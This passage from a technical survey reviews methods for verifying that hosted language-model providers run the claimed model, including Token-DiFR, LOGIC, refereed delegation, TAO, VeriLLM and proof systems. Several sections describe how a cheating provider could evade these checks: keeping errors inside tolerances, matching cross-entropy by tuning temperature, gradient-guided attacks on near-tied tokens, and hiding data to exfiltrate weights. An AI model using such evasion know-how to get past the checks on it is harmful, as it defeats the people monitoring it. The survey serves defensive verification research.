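A provider may also return a token that the verifier's top-k or top-p filter would have removed. The gap is then infinite, so the verifier caps all gaps at some maximum. Suppose the cap is 5 and an answer has 1,000 tokens, of which 990 match, nine have a gap of 0.1 and one is a filtered token. The average gap is 0.0059, and the filtered token contributes 0.005 of that. A lower cap makes the average less sensitive to such rare events, which helps detect quantization, while a higher cap is better for detecting rare bugs. Karvonen and colleagues found that a well-chosen cap can reduce the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

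### Setting the threshold

The verifier needs calibration runs to know what average score an honest provider would get. Karvonen and colleagues used vLLM on one H200 as the reference. Their other honest runs changed the GPU, the number of GPUs or the serving program, and each dishonest run changed one setting that matters. They fitted the detector on half of the tokens and tested it on the other half. For each test, they drew between 1 and 10,000 tokens from a single setup and averaged the scores.

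They also suggest a simpler procedure for everyday use. The verifier takes one reference setup, makes a small deliberate change to it, such as switching to an FP8 cache, and treats the resulting score as the limit. This avoids measuring every kind of honest machine. But the verifier then accepts any provider that uses an FP8 cache, even if the specification doesn't allow one.

### How many tokens a verdict takes

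Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. AUC here is the chance that a dishonest batch scores higher than an honest one. It covers every possible threshold, including those that would reject a large share of honest providers, so it can make a check look better than it is in practice.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore also report a version restricted to false rejection rates below 1 per cent. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, the ordinary AUC for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens is 0.9993 and the restricted one is 0.977. On the restricted scale, a check that catches nothing gets just under 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The scores therefore convert into the share of dishonest batches caught, averaged over false rejection rates from 0 to 1 per cent. With honest runs from both A100s and H200s, the shares are:

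| Tokens | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% | 8% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| 300 | 95% | 18% | 100% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 44% | 100% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 86% | 100% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Small departures from the claimed model take more tokens to detect because they leave most tokens unchanged, and a matching token is no evidence either way. A batch of several thousand tokens usually spans many answers, so the verdict applies to the provider's service as a whole and doesn't identify which answers were wrong.

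The two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, gave much better results. Token-DiFR detected all four departures almost perfectly within a few thousand tokens, even when the honest runs came from different GPUs and serving programs.

### What it costs to accept more hardware

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the temperature column stays at zero because one of the accepted honest setups differs from the reference more than the dishonest one does. Karvonen and colleagues' raw scores show how this happens. In the table below, the average gap leaves out filtered tokens, and the last column adds them back with a gap of 5, a value chosen for illustration:

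| Setup | Average gap | Filtered tokens | Average including filtered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, same H200 setup as the verifier | 0.00 | 0.01% | 0.00 |
| Honest, four H200s or four A100s | 0.00 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Honest, one A100 | 0.02 | 0.11% | 0.03 |
| Honest, Hugging Face on an H200 | 0.06 | 0.24% | 0.07 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.00 | 0.40% | 0.02 |
| FP8 weights | 0.01 | 0.27% | 0.02 |
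| FP8 cache | 0.02 | 0.40% | 0.04 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.05 | 1.14% | 0.11 |
| Wrong seed | 0.27 | 0.01% | 0.27 |

A verifier that accepts only its own H200 setup can set the threshold just above zero, and every departure in the table scores above it. If the verifier also accepts a single A100, the threshold has to be above 0.03, and the higher temperature scores below the threshold. Checking more tokens doesn't help, because it only measures the average score more precisely, and that average is below the threshold. The ordinary AUC for temperature reaches 0.77 at 10,000 tokens, which is about what one would expect from a setup that scores higher than three of the four accepted setups and lower than the fourth.

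The four main tests don't include FP8 weights, but their average is about as low as the higher temperature's. A verifier that accepts a single A100 would therefore probably struggle to detect FP8 weights on this model too. This matters more than the temperature result because FP8 weights, unlike a slightly higher temperature, save the provider money.

If the verifier also accepts Hugging Face, the FP8 cache also falls within the honest range, so Karvonen and colleagues left Hugging Face out of their main honest sample. They could still detect 4-bit weights with Hugging Face included. Detection appears to depend on the filtered tokens, because the average gap in the table is lower for 4-bit weights than for honest Hugging Face runs.

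It isn't clear why this model varies so much more than the other two. Karvonen and colleagues mention its mixture-of-experts design and the current serving software as possible causes.

The best remedy is for the provider to declare its hardware and software in advance, and for the verifier to compare the provider's scores only with honest runs on the same setup. When the provider and verifier used matching machines, Token-DiFR detected even the smallest departures within a few thousand tokens.

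Calculating several scores from the same replay also helps, and takes almost no extra computation. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that, for 1 per cent of tokens, picked at random between the two most likely options. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap couldn't distinguish this bug from honest variation. A second score, which used only the largest 0.01 per cent of gaps, detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

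### Comparing internal numbers

Activation-DiFR, a second method from the same researchers, compares the model's internal states instead of its tokens. A state may contain 4,096 numbers, and sending them all would use a lot of bandwidth, so the provider sends only a few weighted sums of them, called a random projection. A shared seed determines the weights, so the verifier can calculate the same sums from its own replay. The score is the distance between the two sets of sums.

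For example, suppose a state has only three numbers. The provider gets (2, 1, 4) and the verifier gets (2, 1, 5), so the states are a distance of 1 apart. With weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, the provider's sum is 4 and the verifier's is about 4.67. Changes in several numbers can cancel out in a single sum and hide a difference, but they rarely cancel out in several independent sums at once. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, enough random sums approximately preserve the distances between states.

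Internal states change a little even when the chosen token stays the same, so every token provides evidence. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, checking two tokens was enough to catch 97 per cent of batches with 4-bit weights, using the same conversion as before. Checking eight tokens caught 86 per cent of batches with an FP8 cache, the same share as Token-DiFR caught with 3,000.

Accepting different hardware also increases the amount of data the provider must send. Detecting an FP8 cache on Qwen3-30B-A3B with a restricted AUC of 0.999 from a stretch of 32 tokens requires the provider to send 0.28 bytes per token if both parties use H200s. If the provider uses an A100, that rises to 7.25 bytes per token, or 26 times as much.

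Activation-DiFR doesn't check the sampling. A provider that uses the wrong seed or temperature still runs the right model over its own text, so its fingerprints are correct. The detector still had a standard AUC of around 0.87 in tests of these two cases, probably because each dishonest run used a single kind of machine while the honest runs came from several, so it was partly distinguishing between machines. At false rejection rates below 1 per cent, it did little better than guessing.

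### Checking public hosts today

At temperature 0, the random numbers drop out of the formula, so the verifier needs no seed and the gap is the highest logit minus the logit of the provider's token. In the version of the paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone can therefore check a host of an open model without the host's cooperation.

In their test of the five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, they scored about 500,000 tokens from each host, using the same 2,000 prompts. For comparison, they ran the model themselves in BF16, with FP8 weights, with an FP8 cache and with 4-bit weights. Groq scored between BF16 and the FP8 cache, consistent with the near-BF16 service it advertised. SiliconFlow scored close to FP8 weights, as advertised. Hyperbolic scored higher, as did Cerebras and DeepInfra, the two hosts with the older prompt template.

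The result for the first two hosts is useful confirmation, because a very different model would be unlikely to score so low. For the other three, the test shows only that something differs, and a verifier would have to match the prompt template before drawing any conclusion about the weights.

A verifier can check ordinary traffic at higher temperatures only if the provider lets customers set the seed and discloses how it turns the seed into random numbers. The sampling code is usually only a few dozen lines, so disclosing it is a small request. According to the ICML version, a verifier who knows the seeds can check any logged request afterwards. Providers that use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject, would also have to record how each token was chosen. Karvonen and colleagues propose a method for this but haven't tested it.

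### Checks based on token probabilities

If the provider won't share a seed, the verifier can still measure how surprising each token is. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier's model assigns to the provider's token. In the earlier example, "red" gets 0.5, "blue" 0.9 and "green" 3.5. A wrong model tends to produce tokens that are unlikely under the right one, so its average cross-entropy is higher. Karvonen and colleagues found that detecting some departures, such as quantization, takes 5 to 10 times as many tokens with cross-entropy as with Token-DiFR. Cross-entropy was better at detecting the temperature change on Qwen3-30B-A3B, because a higher temperature directly makes the tokens more surprising.

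The average also depends on the text. A list of consecutive numbers is predictable and a list of random ones isn't, even if the right model wrote both. To correct for this in their test of long outputs, Wu and colleagues subtract the surprise expected under the reference model at each position. An honest provider should then average zero, but a dishonest one can too, because making more predictable choices than it should can cancel out the extra surprise from using a different model.

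Karvonen and colleagues demonstrated this weakness by running a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B and adjusting its temperature until its average cross-entropy matched the reference. Detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance. Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit weights because, with the seed fixed, the provider has to produce particular tokens, not just match an average.

*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a check that the company Inference.net designed for its network of independently owned GPUs. For each token, the provider returns the 20 highest token probabilities along with the text. Most serving programs can already do this, and the compressed data is 25 to 31 bytes per token. By default, the verifier picks ten positions in the answer at random, calculates its own probabilities there, and compares the two sets of probabilities with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test finds the largest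 difference between the two cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value.

The verifier accepts the work if the p-value is at least 0.95. Honest providers can meet this threshold because both collections describe the same tokens at the same positions, so an honest provider's numbers are almost identical to the verifier's. If the two samples were independent, honest p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 95 per cent of honest providers would fail. The p-value is therefore used as a similarity score, and the threshold has to be set from experience.

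Singh tested this on Llama 3.2 3B with 10,000 prompts. Honest H100s and RTX 4090s scored above 0.999, an FP8 version scored about 0.15, and a smaller 1B model scored about 0.006. Singh reports complete separation between honest and dishonest providers. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one small model and two kinds of GPU. The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B suggest that other models could be harder to check.

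Singh presents LOGIC as a defence against providers that read the prompt with the right model and then write the answer with a cheaper one. It catches a provider that returns the cheaper model's probabilities. But it has the same weakness as fingerprints, because the provider could run the right model once over the finished text to get the right probabilities. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* therefore puts LOGIC in the same category as TOPLOC.

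### Tests that need only the text

Some checks use only the provider's answers and test whether they look like those of a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from both sources and count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. If both sources have the same distribution of answers, an answer from the provider and one from the trusted copy should match at as many positions, on average, as two answers from one source.

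Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 20 positions on average, and so do two answers from the host, but an answer from the trusted copy and one from the host agree at only 17. The test statistic is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6, whereas identical sources would give about 0. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the verifier can repeatedly shuffle the labels that show which source each answer came from and count how often the statistic is at least 6. The statistic is calculated from each position separately, so it misses changes that affect only how different parts of an answer fit together.

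In simulations with 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 per cent against models that were quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that marks their text as machine-made), at a false rejection rate of 5 per cent. These simulations compared tokens, but an ordinary API returns characters, which makes the test less sensitive. When comparing characters, it detected a swap every time for most pairs of models, but caught a swap between the 8-billion and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 only 75 per cent of the time.

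Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 Llama endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024, and it flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They counted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as honest, and they compared prompt token counts to make sure that their template matched the hosts'. Some differences were large; Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test doesn't show whether a difference comes from another model, a compressed one or altered sampling settings. Perplexity's answers also varied less than the original's, which would fit a change in the settings.

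A test can also flag a trivial difference. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that Gao and colleagues' method flagged Hugging Face's hosted version of Mistral 7B every time, because a missing space at the beginning of each answer shifted all the characters by one. Once they restored the space, the flagging rate fell to 21 per cent.

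Their own test takes only one answer per prompt from the provider and generates 100 with a trusted copy of the model. It scores each answer by how far down the trusted copy's list of likely tokens the answer's tokens are, and ranks the provider's answer among the 100. If the provider runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If the provider's answers to 100 prompts cluster at one end, it is probably running a different model.

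Zhu and colleagues measured how often the test detected a substitution, averaged over cases in which the provider replaced anywhere from none to all of its answers. For 4-bit weights, the average detection rate ranged from 39 to 64 per cent across three models. For 8-bit weights, it was 13 per cent for one model and 5 per cent for the other two, which is no better than the test's 5 per cent false rejection rate. The test detected a hidden prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules much more often, at average rates of 86 to 90 per cent.

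When an honest provider used an A100 and the verifier an A6000, the test flagged the provider 6 to 9 per cent of the time, close to the intended 5 per cent. The test is insensitive to rounding differences between GPUs because they barely change how often the model gives each answer, but it is insensitive to 8-bit weights for the same reason.

The methods compare as follows:

| Check | What the provider supplies | What the verifier needs | What a pass supports |
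|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Text and a known seed, or text at temperature 0 | The weights | The right model and sampling produced the text |
| Activation-DiFR | Fingerprints | The weights | The right model processed the text |
| LOGIC | Token probabilities | The weights | The right model processed the text |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | Answers from a trusted copy | Answers to the test prompts look alike |
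| Rank-based uniformity test | Text | The weights and 100 answers per prompt | Answers to the test prompts look alike |

The last two can't judge a single answer, because a different model could also have written it, but they don't need the provider's cooperation. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, describes Model Equality Testing as the only inference verification method it covers that a customer can use alone. It adds that the customer needs reference weights to establish the model's identity, and that with a closed model they can only compare the service's answers with its past ones.

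Customers of resellers are an exception, since they can compare the reseller's answers with those from the maker's own service. Zhang and colleagues applied the test to three shadow APIs and found differences, including in one reseller's GPT-5. They warn that passing the test doesn't certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) takes a similar approach with single-token answers. Its method requires a trusted deployment for comparison but no weights or logits, and it uses at most a few hundred tokens per audit.

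### How far can a cheat stay within the tolerance?

Any departure from the claimed computation that changes the numbers by less than the tolerance will pass. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), which concerns checks on matrix multiplication, describes the tolerance and the room it gives an attacker as "one quantity". A provider that knows the tolerance can also limit its cheating to stay within it.

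The scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B give a rough idea of how much cheating an average score could miss. If the verifier accepts single A100s, a provider with H200s could run 4-bit weights for nearly a quarter of its tokens before its average exceeded that of an honest A100. Scoring each answer separately would expose much of this, because an answer of 300 tokens is enough to catch 4-bit weights about 95 per cent of the time. Scoring answers separately wouldn't expose an FP8 cache, which takes thousands of tokens to detect.

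Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem when the cheat knows the rule. In *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), a related check on multi-step AI workflows accepted all 15 honest results and rejected every result that belonged to a different question. When the cheats took the threshold into account, it rejected at most 3 of 15, and taking more samples made no difference. The experiment was small and tried only two attack designs, but it shows that catching careless cheats is little evidence that a check will catch careful ones. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

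More precise arithmetic would leave less room for cheating. Jin and colleagues found that in BF16, small deliberate changes to a model's internal numbers can be about as large as honest rounding differences, so no threshold separates the two without many false rejections. They recommend FP32 as the minimum for verification. Two less demanding ways to limit cheating are declaring the hardware, which narrows the range of honest results, and sharing a seed, which leaves the provider little choice of tokens.

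Any remaining tolerance also lets a provider hide some information in its answers. Cankaya notes that statistical checks can limit the amount but can't reduce it to zero. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports a limit for Qwen3-30B-A3B of less than 0.5 per cent of what an unchecked provider could hide.

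## Can a dispute be narrowed down to a single operation?

Two parties who disagree about a long computation can narrow the dispute to one operation where they start from the same numbers but get different results. A referee then needs to recompute only that operation. But if honest machines round differently, the search ends at a harmless rounding difference and the referee punishes an honest party. Verde avoids this by making every machine do the arithmetic in the same way. TAO instead allows a small error in each operation, which lets providers keep their ordinary kernels but leaves some room to tamper with the output when the choice between tokens is close.

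### Searching for the disputed step

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, consider a customer with little computing power who gives the same job to several servers. Their protocol gets the customer the right answer if even one server is honest, whereas a vote needs an honest majority. They call this approach refereed delegation in *Refereed delegation of computation*. With two servers, it works roughly as follows:

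1. Each server runs the job and hashes the complete state of the computation after every step.
2. If the final hashes differ, the referee asks both servers for their hash from halfway through. If those match, the referee searches the second half, and otherwise the first half.
3. The referee keeps halving until one step remains. The servers agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it.
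4. The referee recomputes the step and rejects any server that got it wrong.

For example, suppose a job has eight steps and the servers' final results differ. The referee finds that their hashes match after step 4, differ after step 6, and match after step 5, so it recomputes step 6.

A dishonest server can't avoid being caught by inventing hashes. Its record begins with the correct input and ends with a wrong output, so at least one step must be wrong, and the search always ends at such a step.

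Each round halves the number of steps still in dispute, so a million steps take about 20 rounds (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). For a language model, the natural step is an operator, meaning one function on a block of numbers, such as a matrix multiplication. A model with 5,000 operators that generates 600 tokens performs 3 million of these steps, so the search takes 22 rounds.

### Someone has to check

Refereed delegation protects the customer only if at least one honest party runs the computation. If all the servers return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute. Arun and colleagues note that if all the servers are dishonest and return different answers, the referee will still accept one of them.

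To avoid paying for every job twice, many systems, including EigenAI, use optimistic verification, which reruns a job only if someone challenges its result in time. *Game of Coding* (2026), a paper on decentralized computing, points out that one honest challenger is enough even when most participants are dishonest, but that the challenge period often lasts several days.

Challengers also need a reason to check providers' results. If providers are nearly always honest, a challenger spends money on reruns and almost never wins a reward. But if everyone stops checking, cheating becomes safe. This is the verifier's dilemma. One solution is to fund random audits from customers' fees.

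### Why honest rounding breaks the search

Suppose an honest provider uses an H100 and an honest challenger uses an A100. The two chips round differently, so some operator soon gives them different results, and the search leads to that operator. The referee recomputes it and gets the provider's result, the challenger's or a third one. In each case, at least one honest party loses.

Rounding differences can also protect a cheating provider. Suppose the provider with the H100 uses the wrong weights in layer 20. Because of rounding, the challenger's numbers already differ from the provider's in layer 1, so the search ends there and never reaches layer 20. If the referee also has an H100, it will find that the provider computed layer 1 correctly and rule against the challenger.

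Alves and colleagues therefore treat identical bits as a requirement for settling disputes. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes two ways to settle disputes while keeping floating-point numbers. The parties can fix the order of every operation, or they can agree on how much error to accept. The conclusion in *Game of Coding* that optimistic verification doesn't work for approximate computing is therefore too strong.

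### Making every operator reproducible

Verde, a system by Arun and colleagues, uses the RepOps library to fix the order of floating-point operations. They describe the dispute procedure for training and say it extends directly to inference. The parties first find the training step at which their results diverged, and then the operator within that step.

Saving the model's state after every training step would take too much storage, so each party saves it only at intervals. In a dispute, both rerun the interval where they diverged and save more states within it. With 20 saved states at each level, they repeat at most 1/20 + 1/400 + … of the training, or about 5 per cent. The referee asks for all the hashes at a level at once, because hashes are short and one large round is quicker than several small ones.

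Within the disputed step, each party lists every operator with its connections and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The root of a hash tree over this list also serves as the commitment for the whole step, so a party can't tell one story in the first stage and another in the second. At the first entry where the lists differ, there are three possibilities:

- The parties disagree about which operator comes next or where its inputs come from. The referee looks this up in the published model.
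- They disagree about an input. The referee traces it back to the agreed starting state or to an earlier operator whose output both accepted, using only hashes.
- They agree on the inputs but not on the output. The referee recomputes the operator.

Recomputing one operator takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. But two providers must each run the whole job, and RepOps roughly doubles the running time of an 8-billion-weight Llama in FP32, so the customer pays for about four ordinary FP32 runs.

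### Accepting each operator within a bound

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) keeps ordinary kernels and accepts an operator's result if its error is within a limit. It sets this limit in two ways.

The worst-case bound comes from the theory of rounding. In FP32, each addition changes its result by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴. If *s* is the exact sum of *n* numbers xᵢ and *ŝ* is the computed one, then:

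|ŝ − s| ≤ (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) × Σ|xᵢ|

For 4,096 numbers that are each 1 or −1, the bound is about 1, which is loose because it assumes that every rounding error goes in the same direction. If the errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and (n − 1)u shrinks to about 4u√(n − 1). The bound then falls to 0.06 and holds for any one sum with at least 99.93 per cent probability.

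Yao and colleagues derived the measured bound from honest runs of each model on 50 inputs and four kinds of GPU, comparing every operator's results between each pair of GPUs. For each operator, they recorded the largest median error, the largest 99th-percentile error and the same for other percentiles, then tripled these values to set limits with a safety margin. A provider can't push every number to the maximum, because the limits also cover the typical error. For language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds.

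A dispute then runs as follows:

1. Before offering the service, the model's owner publishes hashes of the weights and the list of operators, along with the measured limits.
2. The provider answers a request and publishes a hash that covers the input, the output and its setup.
3. A challenger reruns the request and opens a dispute if the difference exceeds the measured limits.
4. The provider cuts the list of operators into consecutive slices and publishes hashes of the numbers that enter and leave each one. The challenger picks the first slice whose output is outside the limits, which means accepting everything before it. They repeat this within the slice until one operator is left.
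5. If that operator's result is outside the worst-case bound, the provider loses. If it is inside, a committee reruns the operator and votes on whether it meets the measured limits.

In the example with the wrong weights, the rounding differences in the first 19 layers would be within the limits, so the search would continue to layer 20.

Using a committee weakens the guarantee because a majority of its members must be honest. The worst-case check doesn't require a vote, but it is looser. Committee members only have to run one operator, so a large committee is at least practical.

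For Qwen3-8B, halving the list of operators each round isolated a single operator in 13 rounds. The challenger's computation during the dispute was 0.46 to 1 times that of one pass through the model. Using more slices per round saves time. With BERT-large, a smaller model, 12 slices reduced the search from 11 rounds to about three. The tests covered only single passes. To dispute a whole answer, the parties would first have to find the token at which their results diverged.

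Yao and colleagues report 0.3 per cent extra latency when nobody raises a dispute. That figure compares FP32 inference with and without the settings that make results repeatable on a single machine, so it leaves out the overhead of switching to FP32 for a provider that now uses BF16. TAO's worst-case formula wouldn't apply to BF16 on tensor cores, because it assumes rounding to the nearest value and tensor cores cut off the extra bits instead.

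The system raised no disputes against honest runs in tests with 1,000 inputs. That result is consistent with a false dispute rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, but a provider that faces 300 checks needs a rate below one in 5,800. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that new chips, kernels or libraries may exceed the limits, so someone has to measure each one before providers can use it safely.

### Hashes for the record, a tolerance for the arithmetic

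TAO uses hashes at every stage to hold the provider to its weights, its inputs and the numbers it reported, not to decide whether the arithmetic is right. Without them, a provider could wait to see the challenger's results and then adjust its own to fall within the limits. Hashes work for this because copying a stored number involves no rounding, so an honest provider can always produce the same bits it hashed earlier, even if no other machine would have computed them.

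*VeriLLM* applies the same division of labour to a network in which each computer holds only some of a model's layers. For each group of layers, a public random draw picks one computer to generate the answer and several to verify it. The verifiers take the recorded inputs to their layers and process the finished text in one pass. The procedure also has to catch lazy verifiers who approve everything without doing the work:

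1. Each verifier publishes the root of a hash tree over its own results for the last token.
2. Only then does it receive the provider's numbers for comparison.
3. A random draw picks some positions, and the verifier reveals its numbers there, with proof that they belong to the tree.
4. A program on a blockchain checks that these numbers are close enough to the provider's.

Two honest verifiers with different chips will publish different roots, and both can pass. A verifier that skipped the computation has no suitable values to reveal, because it had to commit before it saw the provider's numbers or knew which positions would count.

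The paper puts the overhead of verification at about 1 per cent of inference. But in its timings for a 7-billion-weight model, the verifiers' pass took 33 milliseconds and generating the answer took 1,278, which makes the overhead 2.6 per cent. Several verifiers repeat the work, and the saving would be smaller on a busy server.

With the chosen limits, *VeriLLM* reports catching 99.85 per cent of attacks and rejecting 1.9 per cent of honest runs. Because some honest runs are rejected, the system allows one appeal to a larger committee. In the paper's example, an accepted provider earns 6, a rejected one loses 2, and one that appeals and fails loses 10. An appeal is therefore worthwhile only if it has more than an even chance of success, which should encourage honest providers to appeal and deter cheats. If 60 per cent of the network's verifiers are honest, the appeal committee needs about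 230 members to be right 99 per cent of the time. A larger committee can't help an honest provider whose chip falls outside the limits, because honest verifiers will keep rejecting it.

AFTUNE, the system that Jin and colleagues built, is meant for closed models. The customer can't see the weights, so the check runs on the provider's premises in a protected part of a processor that the provider can't alter. This area is too small for a large model, so AFTUNE checks one block of layers at a time. After using the published hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the block's records, it recomputes the output from the recorded input and accepts it if the relative difference is below a limit:

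‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ ≤ τ

Here *y* is the recorded output, *ŷ* is the recomputed one, the bars denote the overall size of a list of numbers, and *τ* is the tolerance.

Checking a four-layer block of Llama 3.1 8B, one of eight in the 32-layer model, took 12.5 seconds. A provider that replaced the whole model would probably fail a check of any block, but one that tampered with only one block would escape a single random check seven times out of eight. The other blocks would still pass because each is checked against its own recorded input, even if an earlier block computed that input incorrectly.

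### Can permitted errors add up to a different answer?

A provider that knows the limits could add a small error to every operator, keeping each within its limit but choosing them so that they all push the output towards a different token. Yao and colleagues found that errors in honest runs did not build up from the first operator to the last, but this does not prevent deliberate errors from building up. If 5,000 operators each add an independent error of the same size, the errors partly cancel and typically total about 70 times one error (the square root of 5,000), whereas an attacker who lines them up gets a total of 5,000 times one error.

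Yao and colleagues tested this by giving an attacker full knowledge of the model and the limits. For each input, the attacker tried to make the model predict each of five other tokens, using the model's gradients to find the most effective permitted errors. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Limit on each operator | Attacks that changed the token | Average shift towards the target when the attack failed, in logits |
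|---|---|---|
| Measured errors | 0% | 0.8–0.9 |
| Three times the measured errors | 0% | 2.1–2.3 |
| Worst case with partial cancellation | 0.6–2.4% | 7.3–8.4 |
| Full worst case | 6.4–12.6% | 18.9–21.2 |

The worst-case bounds are too loose to use alone. The measured limits look safe, since none of 1,250 attacks succeeded, but the targets were hard to reach. The attacker's five target tokens came at random from five ranges of the vocabulary, sorted by how far they were behind the top token. Even in the closest range, the gap averaged about 18 logits.

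An attacker would do better to target positions where the top two tokens are nearly tied. In Cooper and colleagues' measurements on other models, the gap was below 0.1 at about 1 per cent of positions. If the share of positions grows in proportion to the gap, the gap is below 0.8 at roughly 8 per cent of them. The attack might not move the runner-up as far as it moved random tokens, but a small change is enough to reverse a near-tie, and no tolerance above zero can rule out every such reversal.

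Jin and colleagues ran a similar attack on AFTUNE, making small changes at every boundary between blocks. Some attempts aimed only to switch the prediction to any other token, which is easier than forcing a random one. In FP32, even the smallest changes that worked were orders of magnitude larger than honest rounding differences. One likely reason AFTUNE did better is that it tolerates errors at a few dozen boundaries at most, while TAO tolerates them at thousands of operators. Smaller steps mean less work for the referee but give an attacker more places to add an error.

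These attacks don't save the provider any money, because finding the right errors takes many extra passes through the model. Jin and colleagues add that the search would usually take longer than a customer is willing to wait. Yao and colleagues assume that such an attack costs far more than the payment for the job, so it can't be profitable. Their conclusion is reasonable if the payment is all the provider can gain, but not if the model's answer settles a large bet, as it might in EigenAI.

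For near-ties, Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing on a rule in advance, such as always taking the token that comes first in a fixed order. Honest machines can still disagree about whether the rule applies. If tokens count as tied when their logits are within 0.001 of each other, one machine may compute a gap of 0.0009 and another 0.0011. An attacker who can shift the gap by 0.8 can also decide whether the rule applies.

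A limit on the final logits would expose a shift that large, since switching GPUs typically changes the gap between the top two logits by only a few hundred-thousandths in FP32. But the dispute procedure couldn't enforce this limit, because every operator would pass when checked on its own. The referee would have to rerun the whole model to show that the provider had cheated.

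## Do cryptographic proofs or trusted hardware avoid the problem?

Both methods avoid comparing one machine's rounding with another's. A cryptographic proof lets a customer check an answer without having the weights or rerunning the model. But most proof systems work only with an integer version of the model, and in published tests its top token differed from the normal version's at 7 to 18 per cent of positions. Trusted hardware leaves the model unchanged, but the customer has to trust the company that made the chip.

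### What a proof gives the customer

A proof of inference works in three stages:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, once per model.
2. For each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produce this output from this prompt.
3. Anyone who has the commitment, the prompt and the answer can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

A proof is succinct if it is much smaller than the computation and checking it is much faster than rerunning the computation. It is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about the weights. A zkSNARK is both, so the maker of a closed model can use one.

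Checking a long calculation without repeating it may seem impossible, but random tests make it possible. Lim and Yong mention a classic one for matrix multiplication, known as Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose the provider claims that W times X equals Y:

- W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- X has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- Y has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The verifier picks two random numbers, such as 1 and 10, and adds 1 times the first row of Y to 10 times the second, which gives (449, 522). It combines the rows of W in the same way to get (31, 42), then multiplies that by X. This also gives (449, 522), so the claim passes. If the provider had changed the 50 to 51, the combination of Y's rows would have been (449, 532), and the claim would have failed. For two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the full product takes 69 billion multiplications and the test takes about 50 million.

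A customer of a closed model can't run this test because they don't have W. Proof systems use related tests on committed data. The provider commits to the numbers in its computation, then answers random challenges about them, revealing only a few positions. It calculates the challenges by hashing its own commitments, so the verifier doesn't have to send any.

As Lim and Yong point out, a commitment identifies a set of weights, not a "marketing name". With an open model, anyone can download the weights and recompute the commitment. With a closed model, the proofs show only that the same weights produced every answer. That is still useful if someone trustworthy has examined those weights. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) mentions independent evaluators, who could confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get.

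### Why the proved model is a different model

These tests need exact equations. If the provider had rounded the numbers in Y, the two results above would have differed slightly, and honest work would have failed the test. Solberg (2026), describing MoonMath.ai's proof system *Sable*, adds that floating-point inference can give different results for the same inputs, so it isn't a function of its inputs in the required sense. Most proof systems therefore define an integer version of the model with a fixed rule for every rounding. Karim's tritify also does this, but without proofs.

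The arithmetic of the proof limits how precise this version can be. Sable calculates modulo a prime *p* of about 2.1 billion, so two numbers count as equal if they differ by a multiple of *p*. For example, 15 and 1 would be equal with a modulus of 7, and a provider could pass off one as the other. To prevent this, the designer has to keep every quantity in the computation below *p*. Sable's matrix multiplications use 8-bit inputs, which keeps a sum of 32,768 products below *p*.

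A provider that serves the integer version has no rounding problem, because every correct machine gets the same integers. But a provider may want to serve the ordinary floating-point model and prove the integer one. Song notes that an honest provider then has no valid proof for its answer whenever the two versions pick different tokens. The failure also leaks information, because whether a proof exists depends on the model's hidden internal numbers. Song argues that over enough requests, even rare failures would break the guarantee that the proofs reveal nothing.

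### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a zkSNARK system that researchers from Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and other organizations released as open source in November 2026. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model that has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The proving work depends on the number of weights used rather than the total, and the software loads them from ordinary memory in pieces, so a single 80-gigabyte GPU can run the prover.

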